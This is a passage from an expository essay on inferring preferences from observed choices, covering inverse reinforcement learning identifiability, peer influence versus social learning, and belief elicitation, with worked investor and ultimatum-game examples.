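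In the investor's case, let h be 2 for warm terms and 0 for the others. She no longer gets 2 units from warm terms. Instead, she gets 1.26 units (0.9 × 0.7 × 2) whenever she follows her friend and 0.36 units (0.9 × 0.2 × 2) whenever she doesn't, whatever terms they are on. The difference is 0.9, so she still follows him 71 percent of the time. But this investor enjoys doing what her friend does and doesn't care how they get on.

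The original investor might not care about her friend at all. Being on good terms with him could be worth 2 units to her only because he shares his research when they get on well. She would then be following him to get information later, and an observer who inferred that she enjoys following him would be mistaking that motive for social regard.

One member of the family fits any behaviour. If we set h equal to V, the new reward is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the logarithm of π(a|s). We can therefore explain anyone's behaviour by saying that her reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. For the investor, that means −0.34 for following and −1.24 for going her own way, again a difference of 0.9. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the value of every state is the logarithm of 1, which is 0, so a person with this reward has no reason to think about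 the future.

This reward therefore reproduces her behaviour whatever she believes about the future and however patient she is. Without restrictions on rewards, no pattern of choices can rule out any belief about where actions lead. A perfect fit is also no evidence that we have found what someone values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to imitating behaviour by fitting the choice probabilities directly.

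### Why the differences matter in a new environment

It matters which of these rewards is correct because they predict the same behaviour only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the investor's friend can no longer see what she buys, so the chance of warm terms is 0.2 whatever she does. The original investor no longer gains anything by following him, so she does it half the time. The investor who enjoys following still does it 71 percent of the time. The logarithmic reward also predicts 71 percent, because it is based only on how she behaved before the change.

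Researchers often infer preferences in order to make predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a tax cut would do. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates.

In some new environments, every member of the family makes the same prediction. Suppose someone offers the investor a payment worth 0.5 units each time she follows her friend, who can still see her purchases. The transition probabilities have not changed, so adding 0.5 to the reward for following has the same effect for every member. The advantage of following becomes 1.4, and they all predict that she will follow about 80 percent of the time, so an observer can predict her response to the payment without knowing why she follows. Rawat and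 Rust cite research that identifies larger classes of such robust predictions.

Another version of shaping survives a change of environment. In the formula above, h is an expected amount, calculated with the old transition probabilities and attached permanently to the action. If h is instead attached to the state that actually results, the investor receives her advance only when she arrives on warm terms. Cao and colleagues point out that Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that this second kind of shaping leaves the best course of action unchanged in every environment. If the friend cannot see her purchases, the expected advance is the same for both actions, and the prediction correctly falls to 50 percent. Misjudging when someone enjoys a result is therefore harmless, but mistaking a liking for the result for a liking for the action can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes.

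### What restores identification

Economists often assume that they know one action's reward in every state, and they call that action the anchor. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, whose cost was part of the model's specification. With an anchor, they can recover the other rewards in three steps. First, the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference between their values. Second, the anchor's known reward and choice probability give one equation per state for the unknown V, and these equations have a single solution. Third, subtracting the discounted future value from each action's value leaves its reward.

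Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous". The investor example shows why both descriptions are reasonable. Suppose a researcher sets the investor's reward for going her own way to 0 on all terms. The three steps then give a reward of 0.9 for following. The model fits her behaviour exactly, as it would fit any other behaviour, so in this sense the anchor restricts nothing. But the original investor gets 2 units from going her own way on warm terms, so the anchor is false for her. The researcher would conclude that she enjoys following, and would wrongly expect her to continue when her friend can't see.

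Another common assumption, rational expectations, is that people's beliefs about the transitions are correct. The researcher can then estimate all twelve beliefs from what happened after each action. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but when people's beliefs are wrong, the researcher misreads their mistakes as preferences. Suppose the investor thinks that following raises the chance of warm terms by 0.5, when it really raises it by 0.25. A researcher who assumes that her beliefs are correct and that she cares only about warm terms will infer that they are worth 4 units to her, twice their true value. If the researcher doesn't assume what she cares about, then even when her beliefs are correct, her choices fit every reward in the family of shaped rewards.

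Occasionally we know the rewards and can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and co-authors (2025) of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. The state is the score within the game, and the researchers assume that the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then infer from the choice of serves how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The assumed reward is hard to dispute in professional tennis, but an outsider can rarely be as sure of the goal of someone who follows a friend.

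A weaker assumption is that rewards depend only on the state and never on the action. Fu and co-authors (2018) used it to train a simulated four-legged "ant". When they disabled two of its legs, the ant was able to develop a new way of crawling using the learned reward, while an ant trained by a method closer to imitation failed completely. Their guarantee requires each action's effect to be certain rather than random, and Kang adds that the states must be suitably connected. For the investor, though, assuming that rewards depend only on the state would rule out in advance any pleasure in following for its own sake.

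The remaining option is to observe the same person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if the reward is the same in both and their transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently. Each environment gives a family of possible rewards, with one unknown value per state, and the true reward must belong to both families. Equating the two expressions for the reward gives one equation for each action in each state, or six equations in six unknowns for the investor. If the environments differ sufficiently, any solution is unique except for a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. If there is no solution, some assumption must be false.

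When the investor's friend stops seeing her purchases, she is choosing in a second environment. Following no longer affects their terms, so any tendency to follow must come from the immediate reward. If she now follows half the time, she has no direct taste for following. In that case, the 71 percent rate at which she followed in the first environment implies that warm terms are worth 2 units more to her than the average of neutral and cold terms.

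But these two environments cannot reveal whether she slightly prefers neutral to cold terms, because neither of her actions changes the relative odds of the two in either environment. In the language of *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails when one can shape the reward in each environment so that the two results are identical. A third environment, in which following made cold terms less likely than neutral ones, would reveal this preference.

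*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this idea to an observer who can place a person in any environment. The number of environments needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Observers can also compare different people in the same environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. Assuming a shared reward function seems much safer for two robots built for the same task than for two investors.

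Even with one person, the environments must differ enough to separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose the friend becomes a little less attentive, so that following him raises the chance of warm terms by 0.45 instead of 0.5. The original investor would then follow him 69 percent of the time, and the one who enjoys following would do so 71 percent of the time. With 500 observed choices, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two investors. Cao and colleagues note that when environments are similar, the equations can be solvable but very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities.

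The person must also know that her environment has changed. If the investor wrongly thinks her friend can still see her purchases, she will follow him as often as before, and an observer will conclude that she enjoys following him. Deutsch and Gerard had this problem when students behind partitions did not realise that nobody could trace their answers. The two-environment theorem identifies a reward from behaviour and beliefs together, so an observer who is wrong about the person's beliefs in either environment will also be wrong about her reward.

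### When people may not choose well

All of these results assume that people pursue their rewards competently, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her behaviour perfectly must then infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

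Without restrictions on the planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is trivial. Their main argument is that Occam's razor, the principle scientists routinely use to dismiss contrived explanations in favour of simple ones, doesn't solve the problem.

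They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a person's behaviour, including the true one, contains enough information to compute that behaviour by running the planner on the reward. From the behaviour, a few more lines of code produce three absurd explanations:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply outputs what she does.
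- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. The second closely resembles the logarithmic reward, because both explain an agent's actions by the agent's liking for them.

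A further construction reverses the true explanation by negating the person's reward function and making her planner treat every reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel, so her behaviour is the same. The investor who wants warm terms and pursues them sensibly becomes an investor who hates warm terms and reliably pursues them by mistake. The program for this description is only slightly longer, and observing her in more environments can't rule it out, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every one. They differ on what would be good for her, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help.

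The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single symbol and every rival takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that short programs be enough for steps like reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. This requirement seems fair, since a language designed to favour the true explanation would already have to contain that explanation.

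They also believe that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, so applying Occam's razor would lead to the wrong answer. They give reasons for this but no proof. A realistic account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and change their minds about it. The claim is open to doubt, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself work by representing what she wants and how she pursues it. The true explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but we still couldn't identify her preferences by choosing the simplest explanation.

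People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this only because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough. They mention work that starts by treating a person as roughly rational and then uses data to correct the planner. The philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity is similar, since it has an interpreter assume that other people are mostly rational and mostly right.

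Another possible reply is that we can use evidence other than behaviour. A brain that calculates how good each option is and picks the best differs physically from one that picks the worst, and a neuroscientist might see the difference. Such evidence would count heavily against the planner that ignores rewards, but it would be less decisive against the reversed explanation. If some quantity in the brain is lowest for the options a person chooses, we still have to decide whether to call it a cost she avoids or a value she minimises. Almost everyone would call it a cost, and they are surely right, but this judgement relies on the normative assumption that people mostly get what they want.

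Assuming that people are mostly rational rules out the investor who agrees to generous terms by mistake. It helps less with the investor who gives her friend's figure more weight than his information deserves, because she could be mostly rational and still either slightly overestimate his judgement or be slightly attached to him. Knowing how accurate she thinks he is would help distinguish the two.

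## Can more choice data separate the two explanations?

Even without knowing how accurate the investor thinks her friend is, an observer can watch her choose with different people, from different menus, or after she has learned more about the market. Several recent results show that such choices reveal a good deal about social influence, but most establish only whether other people affect her, which is easier to determine than why.

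### Do other people matter at all?

Suppose the investor belongs to one of many investment clubs, and members of some clubs hold far more stocks than members of others. Here are two possible explanations:

- Each member holds 1 percent of her savings in stocks for every year of her own experience, plus half of her club's average percentage.
- Each member ignores what the others hold. She holds 1 percent for every year of her own experience, plus 1 percent for every year of the club's average experience, perhaps because experienced clubs invite better speakers.

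In a club whose members average 10 years of experience, the first explanation implies an average holding of 20 percent, because 20 is 10 plus half of 20. A member with 12 years of experience therefore holds 12 + 10 = 22 percent. The second explanation also gives her 12 + 10 = 22 percent, and the two explanations make the same prediction for every member of every club.

More generally, let y be a member's holding and x her experience, with bars for club averages. If y = γx + δx̄ + βȳ, then averaging over the club and substituting for ȳ gives

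y = γx + [(δ + βγ) / (1 − β)]·x̄.

We can determine γ and the number in square brackets from the data, but not how much of that number comes from the others' behaviour (β) and how much from their characteristics (δ). The average holding only reflects the average experience, so it never varies independently of it. Charles Manski described this reflection problem in 1993.

Members may also have similar tastes that no survey records. Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu (2019), in *Behavioral Influence*, give the example of a group of delinquent high-school students. The students may all have been drawn to crime before they met, or they may be copying one or two influential members. A school trying to help needs to know which is true, because separating the students would do little good if they never influenced each other.

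### Changing the menu

Chambers and colleagues distinguish influence from similar tastes by observing how two people's choices change when the menu changes. They start from a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a person gives each option a fixed weight and chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. Removing one option then leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two others unchanged. To allow for influence, they add a multiple α of the other person's choice probability, q(x), to a person's own weight, w(x):

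p(x) = [w(x) + α·q(x)] / Σ[w(y) + α·q(y)].

The sum runs over the available options. In the example, Dan and Bob read the BBC and the Daily Mail until a third news site, the Conversation, launches.

| Site | Dan before | Dan after | Dan's own weight | Bob before | Bob after | Bob's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 71% | 60% | 0.10 | 78% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Conversation | – | 14% | 0.30 | – | 11% | 0.08 |
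| Daily Mail | 29% | 26% | 0.60 | 22% | 19% | 0.12 |

Dan and Bob both read the BBC most, but the model implies that Dan would prefer the Daily Mail if Bob didn't influence him. Dan's α is 5, so Bob's habits count five times as much for him as his own tastes, while Bob's α is 1. Given α, we can recover Dan's own weight for the BBC by removing Bob's influence: 0.60 + 5 × (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.10.

An observer finds α by first calculating a number β that compares the shifts in one person's choice probabilities with the shifts in the other's. The model fits if and only if β is the same for every menu and every pair of options, is not negative, and is small enough for all the person's own weights to be positive. These three conditions are the paper's axioms. When they hold, α = β/(1 − β), and no other values of α and the weights fit the same choices.

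This works only if the two people's choices differ. If they always choose alike, they may have the same tastes, or one may imitate the other. The calculation also needs very precise data. Dan's β should be 5/6, but applying the formula to the rounded percentages in the table gives about 5.6, which the model doesn't allow. Unlimited data would identify his α, but a few months of browsing history might be far too little.

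Even if we knew α precisely, we would not know why Dan follows Bob. Suppose Dan has no wish to read what Bob reads, but thinks Bob's habits show which site is likely to have the best coverage on a given day. He reads each site as often as he expects it to be the best. If he treats his own experience as one observation and Bob's habits as five, he expects the BBC to be best (0.10 + 5 × 0.70) / 6 = 60 percent of the time. The same formula, with the same α, therefore also describes a Dan who is only learning from Bob.

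### Changing the company

Another approach is to vary who is in the group. In *Revealed Social Networks*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick (2025) model each person's choice as a weighted average of her ideal (what she would choose alone) and the choices of everyone else present. They assume that her ideal stays the same in every group and that her tastes do not determine which groups she joins.

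Suppose the investor divides her savings between stocks, bonds and cash. When she invests alongside Ana, Ana chooses 70% stocks, 10% bonds and 20% cash, and the investor chooses 50%, 30% and 20%. When she invests alongside Ben, he chooses 10%, 40% and 50%, and she chooses 30%, 40% and 30%. Ana's influence has moved the investor in a straight line from her ideal towards Ana's choice, so her ideal must lie on the line that runs from Ana's choice through her own, somewhere beyond her own. The same reasoning gives a second line from Ben's choice. The two lines cross at 40%, 40% and 20%, which must be her ideal, and she has moved a third of the way from it towards each friend's choice.

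With only two assets, all the choices would lie on a single line, and there would usually be no unique crossing point. Chambers and colleagues show that recovering everyone's influence in this way requires at least as many options as people in the group. They trace Manski's difficulty partly to the usual focus on a single number, such as hours worked. They can also use their method to reject the model. If no single ideal fits the investor's choices in every group, she cannot be averaging in the way they assume.

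The weight of one third could still come from regard or from learning. The formula follows if the investor, like the matcher, dislikes making choices far from her friends' choices. It also follows if she is a learner and each friend's signal is half as precise as her own. Her "ideal" is then her best estimate before she sees what her friends do.

To predict choices in new groups, Chambers and colleagues also assume that the ratio between two people's weights stays the same regardless of who else joins. This assumption doesn't distinguish caring about others from learning from them either, because a learner weights independent signals in proportion to their precision, which also keeps the ratios the same.

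### Changing what people notice

A friend's purchase might also just make the investor notice an asset she had overlooked. Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao (2024), in *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences*, separate this effect from influence on how she ranks the assets she notices. They assume that people revise their choices one at a time, after seeing what their peers currently hold. A person notices each option independently of the others, with a probability that depends only on how many of the relevant peers hold it. She always considers one default option, such as buying nothing. They also assume that if some peer affects both attention and ranking, another peer affects only one of them.

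The probability that an investor buys fund V is the probability that she notices it times the probability that she chooses it once she has noticed it. Suppose a friend who buys V affects only her attention, and raises the chance that she notices V from 40 to 80 percent. This doubles the probability that she buys V, whatever her other friends hold.

Now suppose she always notices both V and a rival fund, W, and finds V, W and buying nothing equally attractive. A logit model then gives each option a probability of 1/3. If a friend buys V and this doubles V's weight in the model, the probability that she buys V rises from 1/3 to 1/2, a factor of 1.5. But if another friend already holds W and this has doubled W's weight, the first friend's purchase raises the probability of V from 1/4 to 2/5, a factor of 1.6. The size of the first friend's effect now depends on who holds W, which shows that he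 influences how she ranks the funds.

Kashaev and colleagues apply the method to how Starbucks and Luckin, the two largest coffee chains in China, chose where to open stores among 152 markets. They assume that a chain's stores in neighbouring markets affect whether it considers a market but not how profitable that market is. Starbucks appears to have considered all the markets, while Luckin appears to have overlooked some. Many of the markets Luckin overlooked seem to have been profitable, but a model that leaves out attention would imply that Luckin expanded slowly because profits were low.

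This comes closer to separating information from preferences, because learning that an option exists is a kind of learning. But Kashaev and colleagues define preferences only as a rule for choosing among the options a person notices. If the investor already knows about fund V and thinks better of it because her friend bought it, her rule changes just as it would if she wanted to own what he owns. A peer effect in preferences, as they define it, can therefore be social regard or learning about quality.

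### How a learner's weight changes

Learners and matchers behave differently when the quality of information changes. The table below covers the four investors from earlier who all gave their friend's figure a weight of 1/3, and so named 12 when their own research pointed to 10 and the friend said 16. Suppose their own signals become twice as precise but still point to 10, and nothing else changes.

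| Informational weight k before | Regard weight λ | k after | Observed weight w after | Figure she now names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.26 | 11.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 10.7 |

The pure learner relies less on her friend because she needs him less, while the pure matcher does not change her weight at all. An observer who knew that the investor's precision had doubled and λ had not changed could work out both k and λ from the two observed weights. If her information kept improving, k would fall to 0 and the observed weight would settle at λ/(1 + λ), which reveals λ directly.

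Repeated evidence also separates the learner from the matcher. Suppose a second friend also names 16, but only because he copied the first. A learner who knows this learns nothing new from him and still names 12. A matcher who wants to be near each of her friends, with a regard weight of 0.5 for each, now names (10 + 8 + 8) / 2 = 13. If the second friend had instead done his own research, as good as the first friend's, the learner would also name 13. The source of the second figure therefore affects the learner's answer but not the matcher's.

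Both tests depend on what the investor believes. A learner who wrongly thinks the second friend did his own research will name 13, just like the matcher. The second test also depends on exactly what the matcher wants. If she wants to be near her friends' average, and gives that a weight of 0.5, she will stay at 12.

### When regard changes too

These tests also assume that λ is the same in every environment. If λ can change freely, choices can no longer separate the two explanations. When the investor's weight on her friend falls from 1/3 to 1/5, an observer can attribute the change either to an improvement in her signal or to a fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, setting λ = w/(1 − w) in each environment reproduces any series of weights w with 0 ≤ w < 1.

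The same problem arises in reverse if beliefs can change freely. If the investor's weight stays at 1/3 when her own signal becomes twice as precise, she may be a learner who thinks her friend's signal has improved just as much. To separate the explanations, an observer must assume limits on how regard or beliefs can change, much as the two-environment theorem required the same reward in both environments.

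Regard can plausibly change along with information. The investor might worry less about disagreeing with her friend once she knows the market well. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2026) describes a less obvious way this can happen, in which better information makes people conform more even though their taste for conformity never changes.

In Orzach's model, people choose one after another, and everyone sees the choices. Each person wants to act on the facts and her own taste, but she also wants others to think her taste is close to average. For students deciding how much to drink, the relevant fact is how harmful alcohol is. At first, nobody knows for sure how harmful it is or what the average taste is. A fixed number κ measures how much people care about seeming average.

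It is easiest to start with a community that already knows both the facts and the average taste. Measure choices and tastes from the average, so that a person with taste v would choose v if she didn't care how she looked. If others infer a taste of αa from a choice of a, she minimises

(a − v)² + κ(αa)²,

and chooses a = v/(1 + κα²). The others' inference is correct only if α = 1 + κα². With κ = 0.16, α is 1.25, and someone whose taste is 10 above the average chooses 8 above it. But if κ is greater than 1/4, the equation has no solution. Everyone then makes the same choice, whatever her taste.

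When people are unsure of the facts, an unusual choice is less embarrassing. A student who drinks very little may have strange tastes, or she may have read something alarming about alcohol. As the public learns how harmful alcohol is, the second explanation becomes less plausible, so others draw stronger conclusions about her taste and she has more reason to conform. Knowing more about the average taste can strengthen or weaken conformity, depending on how unsure people are of the facts.

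If κ is above 1/4, people eventually all make the same choice, and their choices stop revealing anything before the public has learned either the facts or the average taste. This result depends on people caring about what others think. Orzach notes that if people instead wanted to match others' actions, they would keep learning efficiently, however strong that wish was.

Behaviour that becomes more uniform as evidence accumulates could come from learning, since learners also rely more on public evidence as it improves. Well-informed learners with different tastes would still act on them, but an observer who doesn't know people's tastes in advance could not rule out that they all want the same thing.

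The model also implies that when people have settled on the same choice, telling them about their peers' tastes may lead them to act on their own tastes and information again. Telling them only about the facts will not, at least if their beliefs about tastes and facts are unrelated. Orzach cites a 1998 study by Schroeder and Prentice, in which undergraduates who learned what their classmates really thought about drinking drank about 40 percent less than those who heard only about the health risks. This fits a concern for others' opinions, but a student who hears that her classmates are uneasy about drinking might also conclude that it is less fun than it looks.

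### An experiment with paintings and questions

The experiment in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* shows how much a good design can reveal using choices alone. Each student made 60 choices about paintings and 60 about factual questions, the first 50 of each without any social information. For the last 10 of each, she saw the choices of five students who had seen nobody else's. This rules out both the reflection problem and the possibility that the students had picked like-minded friends.

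The experimenters predicted a student's own preference between paintings A and B from how strongly she had preferred each of them to paintings C and D. If they had asked her the same question twice, she might have repeated her first answer just to be consistent.

Both the students' own preferences and others' choices mattered. On a standard measure of predictive accuracy, where lower is better, the full model scored 3,157, compared with 3,652 for a model with only the students' own preferences and 4,192 for one with only social influence.

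The others' choices influenced students more when they were choosing answers than when they were choosing paintings. The parameter f, the strength of social influence in the model, averaged 2.61 for questions and 1.22 for paintings, although the 90 percent intervals overlap (1.81 to 3.55 and 0.57 to 2.13). The students also started with firmer expectations about the others' answers than about their choices of paintings, which partly offset the difference. Under the average estimates, a student with no preference of her own who sees four of the five choose option A will choose it about 80 percent of the time if it is an answer and 70 percent if it is a painting.

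We would expect this if the students were learning, since other people's choices are better evidence when there is a correct answer. But regard could also differ between the tasks, because a student may mind being the only one to get a fact wrong more than she minds having unusual taste in art. The model's estimates cannot rule this out, because the model includes beliefs about how popular each option is but not about which answer is right.

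When students chose between paintings, the threat of losing 10 euros made them conform more. In other sessions, the outside evaluator instead picked one person to gain 10 euros, and this made them conform less. Learning about the paintings explains neither change, and neither does concern for the other students, since each student had her own money at stake. When they answered questions, neither incentive had any effect, which suggests that conformity there depended less on how the students would look.

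### Observing outcomes as well as choices

An observer might also record how choices turn out. *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning* (Bunting, Diegert and Maurel, 2024) studies people who choose repeatedly and learn from the results, such as workers who know some of their abilities from the start and discover other abilities from their wages. The observer sees only which jobs people take and what they earn, not what they would have earned in a job they left.

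If the workers start with no private knowledge of their abilities, their choices depend on past jobs and wages, which the observer has also seen. The observer can then correct for workers who left. For example, if half of the workers with a low first wage and all of those with a high first wage stay in an occupation, the observer counts each remaining low earner twice. If workers do have private knowledge, Bunting and colleagues also assume that the abilities they have yet to discover, and the random changes in their wages, follow normal distributions.

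The method requires no data on beliefs and allows workers to be overoptimistic or to learn badly. But because it is so general, it doesn't reveal preferences by itself. It recovers how outcomes vary and how likely people are to make each choice given what they have seen. An observer must add a model of how people choose to infer what they want.

Bunting and colleagues do not consider peers, but data on outcomes could also help separate the two explanations for the investor's choices. Suppose she sees a long record of her friend's purchases, each of which gained or lost 100 dollars, and 45 percent of them gained. Following him is now worth 200 × (0.45 − 0.5) = −10 units to a learner, so she stops. An investor who gets a bonus of 20 units from joining him still gains 10 units by following him, so she continues. She would stop only if his success rate fell below 40 percent.

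This works only if the investor has drawn the right conclusion from the record. If she thinks her friend has been unlucky and will be right 55 percent of the time, following him is worth 10 units to her even if she has no social regard. An observer would have to know what success rate she expects in order to distinguish her from the investor who enjoys joining him.

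## What does asking people for their beliefs add, and when can the answers be trusted?

The simplest way to learn what success rate the investor expects is to ask her. Economists call her answer an elicited belief, which is a probability or estimate that someone reports on request, often with payment for accuracy. An accurate answer would give the observer the number missing from every comparison of learners and matchers so far. But people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and some ways of paying for accuracy make their answers worse.

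### Solving for the regard weight

The investor who named 12 after her friend named 16 chose a = (m + λx) / (1 + λ), where m is her best estimate of the share's value. Rearranging gives

λ = (a − m) / (x − a).

The numerator is how far she moved from what she believes, and the denominator is how far she still is from her friend. An observer already knows that a is 12 and x is 16, so λ = (12 − m) / 4. If her own research pointed to 10, the observer can also tell from her report how much she learned from her friend.

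| Best estimate she reports | Regard weight λ | Informational weight k |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The formula for λ doesn't contain her signal, so an observer can infer λ without knowing anything about her research or her friend's. She doesn't have to interpret the evidence correctly either. The investor who had no social regard but overrated her friend would have reported 12, and the observer would have correctly inferred a λ of 0 instead of 0.2.

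An error of one dollar in the report changes the inferred λ by 0.25, which is half the regard weight of the pure matcher. The same error has a larger effect when the friend's figure is close to her choice. If he had named 13 and she had still named 12, λ would be 12 − m, and a one-dollar error would change it by 1. Observers should therefore look for cases where the friend's figure is far from her choice. Averaging over many reports removes random errors but not shared ones. If every pure learner reports one dollar too little, they will all seem to have a λ of 0.25, however many of them the observer asks.

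This method also treats any gap between the investor's choice and her stated estimate as regard for her friend. But she may follow him to stay on good terms only because he gives her his research. If the observer asks only about the share, she will truthfully say that she thinks no better of it, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she cares about her friend. The observer also needs to ask what she expects to learn from her friend later.

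### Paying for an honest answer

A scoring rule pays people according to what they report and what then happens. Suppose the investor reports a probability r that an asset will rise. Under a quadratic scoring rule, she might receive 10 − 10(1 − r)² dollars if it rises and 10 − 10r² dollars if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

10 − 10[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = 10 − 10[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

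Her report affects only (r − p)², which is smallest when r = p, so she expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. Economists call such a scoring rule "proper".

The proof assumes she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average payment. A risk-averse person can make her payment safer by reporting a probability closer to 50 percent. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of her payment and who thinks the asset has an 80 percent chance of rising does best by reporting about 74 percent.

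The binarized scoring rule removes this problem by varying her chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of the payment. She wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the asset rises and 1 − r² if it doesn't, so her overall chance is 1 − (r − p)² − p(1 − p). This is highest when r = p, so she should report p if she wants the best chance of winning, however she feels about risk. An experimenter can run the rule without showing her a formula by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the asset rises, she wins when at least one number is below her report, and if it doesn't, she wins when at least one is above it. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) credits Smith (1961) with introducing this rule and Hossain and Okui (2013) with making it popular.

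Even the binarized rule requires the prize to be equally valuable to the respondent in every state, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying for beliefs. An investor described earlier thinks a gain and a loss are equally likely, but a dollar is worth 1.2 units to her if the asset rises and 0.8 if it falls. Under either rule, she does best by reporting a 60 percent chance of a gain, the same as the learner who believes that number. A paid report is a bet on the asset, so like her other bets, it reflects both her beliefs and how much she values money in each state. An unpaid question avoids this problem because she gains nothing by answering 60 percent instead of 50, but it also gives her no financial reason to think hard or be honest.

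### Generosity or fear of rejection

Experimental economists met the same problem in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, who can accept or reject the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. A proposer may do this because he cares about fairness, but a selfish proposer will also do it if he thinks the responder would reject less. Many researchers nonetheless took these offers as evidence that people care about fairness.

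Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, drew attention to the problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated it with six types of proposer, each with one of two preferences and one of three beliefs. A selfish proposer maximises his expected payoff, while a fair-minded one maximises the expected product of the two players' payoffs. With 10 dollars to share, the six types make the following offers.

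| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer's offer | Fair-minded proposer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising steadily to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5 |
| The offer divided by what he keeps, up to 100% for half | $5 | $5 |
| The offer divided by the whole sum, so 100% only if he gives everything | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer 5 dollars. An experimenter who sees this offer and knows the proposer's belief can infer that he is fair-minded if he holds the belief in the top row, or selfish if he holds the belief in the bottom row. In the middle row, both types make the same offer, so even perfect knowledge of his belief doesn't help. The experimenter would have to watch him in another game as well.

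Researchers have usually assumed that people's beliefs are correct instead of asking about them. Manski finds this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. For example, young people who want to know how much a degree will raise their earnings face the same problems of inference as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that, in experiments, the assumption implies that subjects already know how the different types of people are distributed, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. Without the assumption, that paper's method generally gives only bounds on the distribution.

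### Combining choices with stated probabilities

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) ran the ultimatum game over the internet with a representative panel of Dutch households and asked proposers what they expected responders to do. Each of 377 proposers divided 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, in one of eight ways. An equal split was not available, so the closest offers were 450 and 550 points. Responders said in advance which of the eight offers they would accept.

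After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. Bellemare and colleagues did not pay them for accuracy. The researchers then estimated how much people dislike having less than the other player and how much they dislike having more. They assumed that each proposer tends to choose the offer for which utility times the probability of acceptance is highest. They also used the responders' decisions, which reveal preferences more directly because a responder knows exactly what accepting or rejecting will bring.

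About 92 percent of proposers offered 450 or 550 points. These offers don't necessarily show concern for fairness, because responders accepted offers of 450 points 93 percent of the time but offers of 300 points only 32 percent of the time. A proposer therefore earned about 510 points on average by offering 450, and about 220 by offering 300.

To test their estimates, Bellemare and colleagues used them to predict other people's choices in a dictator game, where the responder has to accept whatever the proposer gives, so proposers don't need to worry about rejection. They compared these predictions with those of a second model, which assumed that all proposers in the ultimatum game knew the true acceptance rates.

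| Offer in the dictator game | Actual share | Predicted using stated beliefs | Predicted assuming correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 450 points | 51.1% | 44.2% | Almost none |

The model that assumed correct beliefs attributed far too much of people's behavior to self-interest. It fitted the proposers' choices in the ultimatum game reasonably well, except for those of younger people, so a researcher who looked only at that game could easily have missed how badly the model misjudged their preferences. Some of the advantage of the model that used reported beliefs may come from letting beliefs differ between people rather than from the accuracy of each report. Even so, unpaid answers to simple questions greatly improved predictions about a new environment.

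The estimates also suggest that different people made similar offers for different reasons. In simulations for men without paid work, young and highly educated proposers offered about half mainly because they feared rejection, while older and less educated ones did because they disliked unequal outcomes.

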